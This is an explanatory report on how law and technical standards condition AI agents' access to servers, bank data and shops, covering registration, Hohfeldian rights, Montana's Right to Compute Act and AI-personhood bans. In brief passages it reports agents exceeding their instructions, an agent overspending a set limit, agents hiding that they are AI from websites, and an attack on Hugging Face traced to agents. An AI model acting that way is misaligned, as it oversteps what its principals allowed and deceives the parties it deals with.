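# Conditional access of AI systems to computing power, data and tools: registration, permission and legal status

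## What it means to make an AI system's access conditional

Access to a computer, a store of data or a piece of software is conditional when whoever controls it admits users only while they meet certain requirements, such as having an account, having proved their identity, having paid or staying under a spending limit. Lawmakers, courts and companies are reworking these conditions because many users are now AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through other software with little supervision. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a finding by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that more than half of internet traffic no longer comes from humans. They also report that requests from AI agents have grown by over 1,700 per cent, but do not say over what period.

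### Agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through other software without a person approving each one. Published definitions share this core but differ in detail. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a system that takes fairly general instructions, forms a plan and uses tools to act on it, such as by sending an email or executing a contract. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 products, set a stricter four-part test. The system must work with minimal oversight, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, change something outside itself rather than only converse, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. In practice, they looked for at least three tool calls made without help and the ability to write to a computer as well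 as read from it.

AI products vary in how much approval they still require from a person. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for the user's consent before a sensitive step such as a checkout, while Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs to the end once the user has started it. Autonomy can also vary within one product, since the same chat window may answer a question and then work alone for a long stretch. A condition attached to a product's name will therefore tend to cover too much or too little, so it is usually safer to attach the condition to the action.

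The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an AI system to work, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. One firm is often both, but if an accountant runs an agent for a client, the accountant is the deployer and the client is the principal. There is usually more than one developer. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the products they studied relied on models from three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), regardless of who had built the product. A business platform such as HubSpot's cannot foresee every use a customer will make of the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. The gatekeeper is whoever can grant or refuse a request for a resource; it may be a cloud provider, a website, a bank or a registry.

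An agent depends on gatekeepers for computing power, data and tools. Computing power means the machines that run its model and any others the task requires. Data means whatever the agent has to read, from public web pages to private account records. Tools are the software it uses to change something, such as a payment service or an order form. Twenty of the 30 products in the index already support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard through which AI models find and use outside tools and data sources.

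### A small firm, a server, a bank account and a shop

Suppose a small bicycle-repair firm tells an agent to rent a server for a stock-keeping program, read the firm's bank account to see what the firm can afford, and order brake pads from an online shop. The firm is both deployer and principal. Each step needs more than one party's agreement.

| Step | Gatekeeper | Whose consent the step needs |
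|---|---|---|
| Rent a server | Cloud provider | The firm, which takes on the contract and the bill; the provider, through its terms of service; the company that handles the payment |
| Read the bank account | Bank | The firm, as account holder; the bank, as operator of the system, unless a statute obliges it to open the account |
| Order stock | Online shop | The firm, for the goods and the sum; the shop, for the agent's use of its site and separately for the sale; the bank or card company, for the payment |

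The server step already works in much this way. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 April that agents could open accounts with it, buy domain names and put software online. To do this, an agent needs an account, a way to pay and an API token, which is a string of characters that a program sends with each request in place of a password. The user first signs in to the payments company Stripe, which vouches for the user's identity. Cloudflare then creates an account, or asks a user who already has one to grant access, and returns a token for the agent to use. Stripe sends a payment token instead of the card number and by default caps spending at $100 a month per provider. A human must accept Cloudflare's terms, but the rest of the process can run without human involvement.

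Stripe vouches for the user's identity. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the general point that customer checks identify the human and give the business no information about the agent.

One party's consent does not count as another's. The repair firm may agree to let an agent shop for it while the shop objects. Staufer and colleagues record that Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet browser because it did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has likened AI assistants that fetch content for a user to human assistants.

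### On record, allowed, and able to hold rights

Registration means entering an AI system, or someone responsible for it, in a record that others can check. Legal permission is consent or a licence that makes otherwise forbidden access lawful, and it must come from someone entitled to give it. Legal status here means legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue and be sued in one's own name.

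Registration, permission and legal status can each exist without the others. A car has a registration but no legal personality, and the registration does not license anyone to drive it. The repair firm can permit its agent to read the bank account although the agent is not listed in any register. The agent has no legal personality, so someone else has to be the party to the server contract.

People understandably confuse registration with permission, because legislators often combine them. Doctors, lawyers and securities brokers must register before they may practise, and Hadfield points out that the state can then punish misconduct by striking them off, so their registration works as a permission. The registry for large AI models that she proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly would also require developers to register before deploying a model, but they would only have to disclose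 facts about it, without meeting a standard or passing a particular test. "Registration" in a statute can mean either a formality or an examination, so a reader has to check what the registrar can refuse.

### What the software checks and what the law requires

Authentication is checking that a requester is who or what it claims to be. Technical authorisation is a computer system's decision to allow a request, whether or not the access is lawful. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assigns these jobs to different standards. OpenID Connect handles authentication with tokens that identify someone, while OAuth handles authorisation with tokens that a program can present to reach a given resource.

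The vocabulary of access can cause confusion because engineers and lawyers may read the same term differently. The NIST glossary describes access control as the decision to permit or deny a subject access to a system's objects, which is something a machine does. It also includes a definition of authorisation, taken from NIST guidance, as a "right or a permission" granted to a system entity. An engineer will read that as an entry in a table of privileges, while a lawyer will read it as a claim about who has consented to what.

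The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 shows why permission should be distinguished from technical access. Under the Act, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised when the person is not entitled to control it and lacks consent from anyone who is. A former employee whose old password still works may therefore commit the offence by logging in. Conversely, an AI agent can have permission but no technical access, as when a shop agrees to let a customer's agent place orders but its own filter against automated traffic blocks the agent.

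A system can authorise a request without authenticating whoever sent it. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo note that a fixed API key does not prove identity, because any person or program that holds the key can use it. They also report that people commonly give agents their own passwords. If the owner of the repair firm does this with the firm's online banking, the bank authenticates the owner, allows the request and records it as the owner's action. Every check succeeds, but the bank does not know that it has dealt with an agent and has not agreed to do so.

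### Why states keep registers

Hadfield defines legal registration as a formal requirement that a person, organisation, property or type of product be known to a government agency before it may take part in a jurisdiction's affairs. Registration lets the state identify who and what is on its territory, which she calls "legibility", a term she takes from the scholar James Scott.

Taxation was an early reason to register land and people. Rulers needed official maps showing who held each plot and what they owed on it, and they needed people to have fixed names so that they could be matched to the records. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE, and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that the names were also used for forced labour and conscription. In ancient Athens, registration also benefited the person registered. A man had to be properly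 registered in his father's village unit to be a citizen, and only citizens could own land or go to court over a contract.

Later registers served other purposes. Land registers let owners use property as collateral for credit. Guilds and chartered companies used membership lists to control who could enter a trade. Today a car must have a unique identification number, and in the United States a securities offering must be on file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, because regulators need to know what exists before they can supervise it. A company's entry gives its name, its address and an appointed recipient for legal papers, so that an unpaid supplier can sue without first finding the shareholders.

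In Hadfield's account of this history, registers serve to make things visible to regulators and to make people and organisations reachable by courts. She argues that AI has made both harder, at different times and through different kinds of system.

Regulators have less visibility into the large language models that followed ChatGPT in late 2022 than into earlier AI, which was mostly part of products or processes with a known owner, such as a bank's method for scoring loan applicants. The newer models serve almost any purpose, so a regulator cannot cover them by listing uses. No established science predicts what they will be able to do. Companies also keep the methods behind them as trade secrets, so a regulator cannot investigate them as it could a car, by buying one and crash-testing it. Hadfield concludes that developers should register their most advanced models and disclose what they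 know about them to the government in confidence. She would require registration for models beyond what the government already understands, whether or not they become dangerous at that point. The register is meant to gather evidence on whether AI is an existential risk, so the case for it does not depend on first settling the dispute between scientists who believe it is and those who find the worry absurd. A weakness of the proposal is that developers can disclose only what they know, and by Hadfield's own account they cannot fully predict their models either.

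As of mid-2025 she found no register specific to AI in the United States, while China already had registration regimes for algorithms and chatbots.

### When a counterparty cannot tell who stands behind an agent

Agents can make it hard for courts to hold anyone responsible. Suppose that the repair firm's agent orders brake pads on credit and nobody pays. To sue, the shop needs a defendant and an address at which to serve papers. Hadfield calls holding the user responsible the "glib answer", because the shop may be unable to find out who the user is. When she wrote, products such as OpenAI's Operator could not complete a purchase until the user had typed in a name and card details, which linked each sale to a person. Cloudflare's arrangement has already removed that step, although the sign-in at Stripe still ties the account to someone.

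Many agents give websites little information to identify them by. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or websites by default that they are dealing with an AI for 21 of the 30 products they studied. Seven products published stable identifiers and network addresses that a site could check a visitor against, and six presented themselves as ordinary browser traffic. These figures come from public documents up to the end of 2025, and the products were not tested, so some agents may disclose more than their makers have documented. Even the better identifiers are incomplete. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a shop confirm that an order came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature does not name the repair firm.

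The gap is wider when the wrongdoing is deliberate. Investigators eventually traced the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to agents run by OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues warn that the next case may involve someone who hides their involvement, or an AI system that acts for no person or organisation and runs on poorly monitored machines. They propose an identifier that works like a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but can be traced through a registry to a responsible legal person. But a licence plate belongs to one durable object, whereas an agent can split into versions, run as a thousand identical copies or merge with another agent, and may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

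People show identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash, and Hadfield and colleagues would likewise ask for more identification from an AI agent that wants to open an account or rent AI chips. On that reasoning, a shop that is paid in advance for brake pads has little need to know who is buying. A company that rents out servers has more need to know, because a rented server can be used to harm people who never dealt with either party. Hadfield thinks private identification schemes are insufficient because they can settle matters only among their own members, not for these outsiders. Yet the August 2026 proposal she co-wrote would begin with industry standards, without new law, and leave verification optional. That may be a quicker way to start, but it does least for the outsiders her earlier argument was concerned with.

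Registering an AI agent does not by itself ensure that anyone will pay for the harm it causes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the possibility that agents may have fraudulent credentials and that businesses may prefer not to check closely. Even when a register identifies someone, a claimant must still show that this person is liable. Hadfield and Koh observe that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that a principal is ordinarily liable only for acts within an agent's actual or apparent authority. The limits of that authority are hard to determine when the instruction is as broad as "Go make $1 million."

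Technical guidance has so far concentrated on the easier half of the problem. Booth and colleagues limited their initial project to agents inside an enterprise, where one organisation has more control over both the agent and the systems it reaches. They left out external agents from untrusted sources, which is how the shop would see the repair firm's agent. In November 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) was still inviting comments through the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence").

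### The decisions in order

The designer of a conditional access scheme must first decide whether the scheme merely permits access or obliges the gatekeeper to give it, and then whether the user, the company or the AI system holds that permission or right. The next decision is what goes on a register and what each entry must contain. The designer can set sensible conditions for computing power, for websites, accounts and data, and for tools only after making these choices. The remaining choices are who checks that agents and their principals keep to the conditions, how a permission can end early, and who reviews the gatekeepers' decisions.

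## How a permission differs from a right

People use the word "right" for several legal positions, and only some of them help a person who is refused access. A firm that claims a right to run an AI agent may mean only that no law forbids it, in which case no cloud provider has to rent the firm a server. In 1913 Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor, classified these positions by what each one requires of other people.

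### Four positions that people call rights

Hohfeld thought that only a claim was a right in the strict sense. When one person has a claim, someone else has a matching duty. A landowner's claim that a neighbour keep off the land is the same thing as the neighbour's duty to keep off.

A privilege is freedom from a duty. A landowner may walk across her land because nobody has a claim that she stay off it, but nobody has to help her across either. "Liberty" is a close synonym and perhaps clearer, since "privilege" in everyday speech suggests a special favour.

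A power is the ability to change legal relations by choice. An owner can sell what she owns, and someone who receives an offer can bind both sides to a contract by accepting it. An immunity is protection against another person's power. The landowner has an immunity against the neighbour because he has no power to sell her land.

When the bicycle-repair firm's agent rents a server, reads the firm's bank account and orders brake pads through a shop's software, all four positions can arise at each step. The firm and the businesses it deals with hold these positions, rather than the agent, because the agent has no legal personality.

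| Position | Renting a server | Reading the bank account | Ordering through the shop's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | With the provider's consent, the firm does no wrong by running its agent on the provider's machine | With the firm's and the bank's consent, the agent's login is lawful | With the shop's consent, the firm may send orders through an agent |
| Claim | Under a rental contract, the provider owes the firm the machine it has paid for | If a statute obliges the bank to open the account, the bank owes the firm that access | Once the shop has accepted an order, it owes the firm the brake pads |
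| Power | The firm can accept the provider's offer and so create a contract | The firm can give or withdraw its own consent to the reading | The shop can end its consent to orders from agents |
| Immunity | If the contract runs for a fixed term with no early exit, the provider cannot end it by giving notice | The shop cannot consent on the firm's behalf to a reading of the account | The shop cannot raise the price of an order it has already accepted |

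### Allowed to run an agent but refused by every provider

Hohfeld used a shrimp salad to show that a privilege can exist without a claim. The owners tell someone that he may eat the salad if he can, but they do not promise to stay out of his way. He wrongs nobody by eating it, but an owner who holds the dish so tightly that he cannot get at the food does not wrong him either. A shop whose filter blocks the agents it has agreed to admit is in much the same position as that owner.

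Suppose that a state forbids anyone to run an AI agent without a licence, and the repair firm obtains one. The licence lifts the state's prohibition but does not require cloud providers to deal with the firm. A provider may refuse because it distrusts agents or does not want small accounts, or it may give no reason. Competition or discrimination law may rule out some refusals, but in general a business can choose its customers. If every provider refuses, the firm must buy its own machine or do without, even with a valid licence. A legislature that wants licensed firms to be able to work must also require someone to supply them.

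The same analysis helps when two parties both say they are within their rights. The repair firm wants to choose the software it shops with, and the shop wants to run its website as it likes. As long as no law forbids the agent's visit, each has a privilege, and the two are compatible because the firm may try to place its order and the shop may block it. Hohfeld insisted that the firm's freedom to try does not imply a claim against being blocked, and that whether it should have one is a matter of justice and policy.

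Each position usually comes from a particular kind of legal instrument. The table shows the typical arrangement in common-law countries, though a statute or a contract can change almost any entry.

| Instrument | What it grants | Against whom | Who can withdraw it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's consent | A privilege: access that would otherwise be unauthorised becomes lawful | The owner who consented | The owner, usually at any time | A defence to an accusation of unauthorised access; nothing if the owner refuses or has a change of mind |
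| Contract | A claim to the service on the agreed terms | The other party | Either party, as far as the terms and the law allow | Damages for breach, and sometimes a court order to perform |
| Government licence | A privilege to do what the law otherwise forbids | The state | The licensing authority, on grounds set by law | Appeal or judicial review; nothing against a private supplier that refuses |
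| Statutory right of access | A claim to admission or supply | The gatekeepers that the statute names | The legislature, by changing the statute | Whatever the statute provides, such as a regulator's order or damages |
| Constitutional protection | An immunity from laws that infringe it | The state, and seldom private firms | Whoever can amend the constitution; courts can also narrow it by interpretation | A court refuses to apply the offending law |

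If a provider's contract lets it close any account without giving a reason, the customer's claim lasts only until the provider decides to end it, and the customer is hardly better off than with bare consent. A licence is often more secure, because public authorities generally have to follow a fair procedure before they withdraw one.

### What Montana's Right to Compute Act protects

In April 2025 Montana became the first US state to enact a "right to compute". The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on the private ownership of computational resources, or on their use for lawful purposes, to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest."

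Under the Act, computational resources include almost anything that helps to process, store or transmit information, from hardware to platforms and services, so both the repair firm's server and the shop's order form qualify. Government actions include permits, tests and conditions as well as outright bans. The Act binds the state, its counties and its cities, but it does not displace federal law.

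A compelling interest must be one "of the highest order in protecting the public", and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The Act gives four examples:

- ensuring that critical infrastructure under the control of an AI system has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
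- preventing or ending common-law nuisances from data centres, such as excessive noise

The list is open, so a court can accept other interests. NetChoice, a technology trade association, describes a similar test in a New Hampshire bill as strict scrutiny (*New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*, 2026). Strict scrutiny is the most demanding standard that American courts apply to legislation, and many laws fail it.

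The Act's wording leaves room for argument about when the test applies. The findings at the start of the Act apply it to any restriction on owning or using computational resources. The operative section, reproduced in the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), adds that the restriction is one "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A city could argue that a challenger must prove such an infringement before the test applies. The challenger could reply that the findings treat the use of computers as part of those rights.

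The Act protects use by an owner or the owner's "invitees", a term that probably includes a cloud provider's customers, but only against the government. It does not oblige any private business to supply anything, so if the provider refuses the repair firm or stops renting to it, the firm has no claim under the Act. The same is true of the bank and the shop. The Act also creates no special remedy or enforcement agency, so a person who objects to a restriction has to go to court in the ordinary way.

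In Hohfeld's terms, the Act mainly gives people an immunity from agencies and local councils, which lose the power to restrict computing unless they can meet the test. It gives much less protection against the legislature, because a later statute can repeal or override this one. State senator Ellie Boldman writes in *Montana should be first to ban data centers* (2026) that she has already requested a draft bill for the 2027 session that would ban large data centres throughout Montana. The Act's findings link the right to the state constitution's protection of property and free expression, but the legislature's view of what the constitution means does not bind the courts.

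Summaries of the Act are worth checking against its text, because they can be wrong. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), which supports such laws, says Montana requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review, but neither is in the enacted text. The Act requires only that a deployer whose AI system controls critical infrastructure develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework.

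### The dispute in Missoula

A lawsuit against the city of Missoula may lead the courts to interpret the test. In October 2026 the city council widened the zoning definition of a data centre, which stopped data centres from expanding within city limits. CubCloud AI, a local company, sued on 4 November. According to Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026), the company has 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data centre in an industrial area, and it wants to put up another building.

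The company's lawyers argue that no compelling interest supports the ordinance, and that a rule covering so small a business cannot be narrowly tailored to problems such as noise and pollution (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The company's chief executive told MTPR that he agrees much larger centres need strict regulation (*Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*, 2026), so the dispute may come down to whether the ordinance is narrowly tailored. The city contends that the Act does not let data centre companies "locate wherever they please". In mid-November it was still preparing its defence.

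Other officials have had to act without guidance from a court. When a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County, the commissioners were unsure whether they could regulate it. "We don't know what we have the power to do," their chair said (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). But in July 2026 Missoula County paused the construction and expansion of data centres for a year while it rewrote its rules, citing their possible effects on noise, heat, air, water and energy use (Drew, *Montana counties take different approaches to data center regulation*).

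### The model bill and its progress in other states

Legislators in other states can copy the *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a nonprofit that drafts legislation for state lawmakers. The model has the same test and examples of a compelling interest as Montana's Act, with blanks where each state can insert articles of its own constitution. It omits Montana's duty to develop a risk management policy for critical infrastructure, but lists such policies as a compelling interest, so a state that adopted the model could impose the duty through another law. Like Montana's Act, the model gives nobody a claim on a private provider.

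Few legislatures have gone as far as Montana's. In late April 2026, LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) listed five other right-to-compute measures, two in New Hampshire and one each in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. LSSC, which opposes many state limits on local government, found that most of these measures drew on ALEC's model.

New Hampshire has so far adopted neither of its proposals. Its House rejected a constitutional amendment in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2026). The other proposal, an ordinary bill, won a House committee's backing 15–0 and passed the full House in March. In May the Senate sent it for further study, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Public submissions on the bill had been 96 against and 11 in favour, according to Cornerstone's *HB1124*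 (2026).

The Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* and the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) were both in House committees in March 2026. A month later, LSSC did not count either bill, or Virginia's, as actively moving. Of these measures, only Montana's is known to have become law.

### Starting from freedom or from registration

Supporters of these laws think the government should have to justify any restriction on lawful computing. *right to compute explained*, by Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, an advocacy group for new technology, makes the fullest case. They argue that the state should punish harmful conduct, such as fraud, which remains illegal whatever software the fraudster uses. They add that requiring prior approval delays people who have done nothing wrong and relies on officials who cannot foresee what a tool will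 be good for. As an example, they cite a Japanese bakery owner whose attempt to solve a checkout problem ended up helping cancer patients.

They also worry that a threshold that today applies only to the largest AI developers could later fall until a family needs approval to run a powerful server at home. Such rules may hurt small firms most. Keith Ammon, who sponsored both New Hampshire measures, told Pluribus News that he feared regulation would favour major companies over startups (*Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*). The repair firm, for example, already has to satisfy a cloud provider, a bank and a shop, and a state permit would let a fourth party refuse it.

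But laws against harmful conduct work only if someone can find the person responsible, which is the first reason for registration. Hadfield worries that this may not be possible with AI agents. An honest firm can easily provide a name and address in advance, but a victim may have no way to discover them later. Timing matters too. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Pluribus News that lawmakers do not want to act too late or not at all, as they did with social media.

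The two sides disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. If the account is in the repair firm's name and the firm fails to pay for brake pads, the shop can sue it, so a register would add little. A register is more useful if the operator is hard to trace, or if the harm is so large that compensation would not make up for it.

It also matters whether the registrar can refuse an entry. Barkley and Chinault's strongest examples concern licensing and approval, and they are weaker arguments against a register that must accept every complete entry. But Barkley and Chinault also object to extra paperwork for people who merely use software to do their work, so they might well oppose a broad register of this kind. They would have some reason to fear that it could become a licence, since a legislature can later allow the registrar to remove people.

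On balance, freedom seems the better default for an agent that works only on its owner's files, but there is a strong case for registering agents that make commitments to strangers.

### Could a duty to register pass Montana's test?

Suppose a Montana agency ordered everyone who runs an AI agent to register their name, address and an identifier for the agent with the state before using it. A court would probably treat the order as a government action under the Act, because it forbids a lawful use of a computer until the person registers. The agency could argue that such a light burden doesn't infringe anyone's rights to property or expression. If that defence failed, the agency would have to show a compelling interest.

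Fraud is on the Act's list, so the agency could argue that the register helps to catch people who use agents to cheat the public. But it would have difficulty showing that the order is tailored to that purpose, because the order also covers an agent that only sorts the repair firm's own stock lists, which deceives nobody. There may also be less restrictive ways to find a fraudster. For example, when an agent opens a Cloudflare account through Stripe, the user has to sign in first, and a court could order the companies to disclose who that user was. A universal duty to register would therefore probably fail.

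A narrower registration duty would have a better chance. The agency could limit it to agents that open accounts or make contracts with members of the public, ask only for the name and address of a responsible person, and keep these confidential unless a court ordered their release. Registration could take effect as soon as the form was complete, and the agency would have no power to refuse it. Even then, the agency would need evidence that victims were failing to trace the people behind agents by other means.

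Hadfield proposes a register of the most advanced AI models because governments do not yet know how dangerous these models are. But the Act requires a restriction to be "demonstrably" necessary, and a court might hold that the state cannot demonstrate a need for the register while the danger is uncertain. The state's best reply would be that preventing a catastrophe is plainly an interest of the highest order, and that no milder measure would reveal what developers keep secret. Neither argument is obviously right, and much would depend on how far the judges deferred to the government on scientific questions.

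The Missoula case could affect all of these predictions. If CubCloud wins because the ordinance treats a small business like a huge one, opponents could make the same argument against a register with no exemption for small or harmless uses. The Act would not apply to a federal register, or to one that private companies ran without any government requirement.

### When registration obliges someone else to give access

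Registration can also give someone else a duty to admit the registrant. Hohfeld discussed an older example, the innkeeper who must take in travellers. In his view, each traveller has a power to create a duty to provide a room by applying properly and offering enough money. The innkeeper owes the duty only to travellers who have done this, not to the whole travelling public all the time. The innkeeper can avoid being subject to this power only by going out of business.

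A statute could treat cloud providers in a similar way. The repair firm would register its agent, ask for a server, show proof of registration and offer to pay. The provider would then have to supply the server unless it had a reason the statute recognised, such as a lack of capacity or a specific security threat. If it refused without such a reason, the firm could complain to a regulator or sue. The provider would remain free to refuse firms that had not registered. Open banking follows this pattern by requiring banks to let approved outside services reach an account at the customer's request. The AI AGENT Act applies the same idea to AI agents.

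This arrangement makes registration worth having, but it also makes providers rely on the registrar's checks, because they can no longer choose their customers. The law should therefore settle who pays if a registered agent causes harm. The registrar also gains influence, because removing one entry would end the firm's claim against every provider at once.

In Montana, the provider might also be able to invoke the Right to Compute Act against the repair firm's right of access, because a law that forced it to rent out its servers would restrict how an owner uses computational resources. The state would then have to show that compulsory access served a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it.

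## Who holds the permission: the user, the company or the AI system

Under present law an AI system has no legal personality, so it holds no permissions, rights of access or legal duties of its own. Laws on unauthorised access, such as the Computer Misuse Act, forbid conduct by persons, so the bicycle-repair firm's AI agent has no duty to stay out of a cloud provider's system.

Legal permission belongs to a person or company, depending on the contract. An accountant who rents a server in her own name to run an agent for a client is responsible for the bill, even if only the client benefits.

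Courts have so far looked for a person or company behind the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites both decisions on companies' responsibility for automated systems. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, has treated an AI agent as a tool.

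Developers may also be held responsible. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation over incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Because that claim concerns OpenAI's own conduct, California may not need to prove which agent did what.

### State laws that deny AI legal personality

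In 2022 Idaho became the first US state to rule out legal personhood for AI. Under its law, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes Idaho's law and a later one in Utah as reactions to campaigns to extend personhood, including to animals and nature.

Utah's ban is the more detailed. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence. These entities include the courts and the legislature itself, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), which challenges the law. The definitions that the Utah Legislature (2024) adopted with the ban cover the rights and obligations of companies as well as those of human beings,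 so a Utah court cannot avoid the ban by treating an AI system as a kind of company.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, enacted in 2023, only leaves AI out of the general definition of "person" in the state's code. The law is narrower than some summaries suggest. The original bill would have prohibited personhood for AI and corporations, but legislators removed the prohibition. A later North Dakota statute could define "person" differently for its own purposes.

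In April 2026 both houses of Tennessee's legislature passed a bill that excludes AI, algorithms, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person", "life" and "natural person" in state law, according to LegiList's *SB 837* (2026). The sponsors' announcement, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House Republican Caucus, 2026), mentions companies that had appointed robots as chief executives. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending on 29 June. The official record would show whether it was signed.

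In June, The Regulatory Review counted at least nine states that had introduced or enacted laws of this kind. Oklahoma's House had passed its bill 94 to 2, and bills were also pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Ohio's bill would deny AI systems legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* (2026). Cody Maynard, who filed a bill in Oklahoma, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports.

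These laws change little for an agent that rents a server today, because it already had no legal personality. They matter more to anyone who wants to give such an agent legal personality.

### One overspent server under four designs

Suppose the repair firm tells its agent to spend at most $100 a month on a server, and the agent agrees to pay $900. Who must pay depends on how the law classifies the agent. The agent could be its user's tool, or a legal object registered to a named person. It could act for an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. Or it could be a legal person itself, with its own assets or insurance.

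| Design | Who contracts for the server | Who is sued over the $900 | If the firm or its owner disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's tool | The firm | The firm | Nobody is left to pay, and the provider can end the contract |
| Registered legal object | The firm, as the person named in the register | The firm | The entry leads nowhere, unless it also names someone else |
| A-corp | The A-corp, through an AI that holds its key | The A-corp, and its owner only in limited cases | The A-corp keeps its property and contracts, and the owner's stake passes to heirs or creditors |
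| AI system as legal person | The AI system | The AI system, with any insurer paying; also the firm, if the law says so | The AI system can carry on with its own assets |

### The agent as its user's tool

Treating the agent as a tool requires no new law. The firm's order reaches the provider through software, just as an order typed into a web form does, and the provider can hold the firm to it. The $100 limit would not normally help the firm, because the provider could not have known about it. The outcome might be different if the provider knew that the order was a mistake. A court that applied the law of agency by analogy would probably also hold the firm to the order, since a firm that gives an agent its account and a payment token appears to have authorised it to buy.

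This gives the firm a good reason to set limits the agent cannot exceed. If the agent paid through Stripe's arrangement with Cloudflare, the default spending cap would stop the payment, although the firm might still owe the money.

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that users can be liable for harm an agent causes even if they could not have foreseen exactly what it would do. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact way it happened, and published incidents have made it well known that agents exceed their instructions. A company director therefore could not responsibly approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. This argument narrows the liability gap that Hadfield and Koh describe, though a user may still escape liability for a kind of harm that nobody had seen before.

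The tool approach works badly when the user is dead, insolvent or out of the court's reach. *How to Count AIs* adds that even a solvent user cannot watch every decision. It compares the approach to a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart liable if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage. The comparison is imperfect because software, unlike an employee, cannot go to prison, but it does illustrate that user liability will not prevent decisions the user cannot watch.

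A legislature could make developers liable instead. Hadfield leaves open whether strict liability, which does not depend on fault, should fall on the user or on the developer of the underlying model. She argues that in either case the law would have to require a public link between each agent and the person or business responsible for it.

### The agent as a registered legal object

*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Natasha Blycha and six co-authors, proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which an independent registry would record AI systems and data as legal objects, meaning things that people can have rights over and duties about. Each entry would link the object to one or more identified legal persons. The AI system would hold no rights, so the design is compatible with laws that deny AI legal personality.

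Every registered object comes with a "smart legal instrument", a legal document whose terms software evaluates for each action the agent takes. Cryptography binds the instrument to the object. The instrument can include a "legal context clause", which brings in the statutes, regulations and court decisions in force when the agent acts.

The repair firm could register its agent with an instrument that allows the agent to rent servers for up to $100 a month. When the agent tries to accept the $900 offer, the check should stop it before any contract exists. If the check fails and the order goes through, the provider can use the register to find the firm and sue it.

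AULA is meant to settle who is legally responsible for the agent and whether that person validly granted its authority, which technical authorisation leaves open. For example, an employee with no power to bind the firm might give the agent a working token. The proposal also covers ownership, since an agent may produce valuable data and can itself be valuable property. If the repair firm's agent builds a useful forecast of demand for brake pads, AULA could settle whether the forecast belongs to the firm or to the software vendor.

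Blycha and her co-authors also connect registration with insurance. They argue that if legislatures made deployers strictly liable without giving them a practical way to manage and insure the risk, the scale of the risk would discourage people from using agents at all.

Software can easily check a price limit, but a term that forbids unreasonable contracts is much harder to check because human judges disagree about what is reasonable. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions and participants outside the framework among its limits. For example, a provider that never consults the register would still accept the $900 order.

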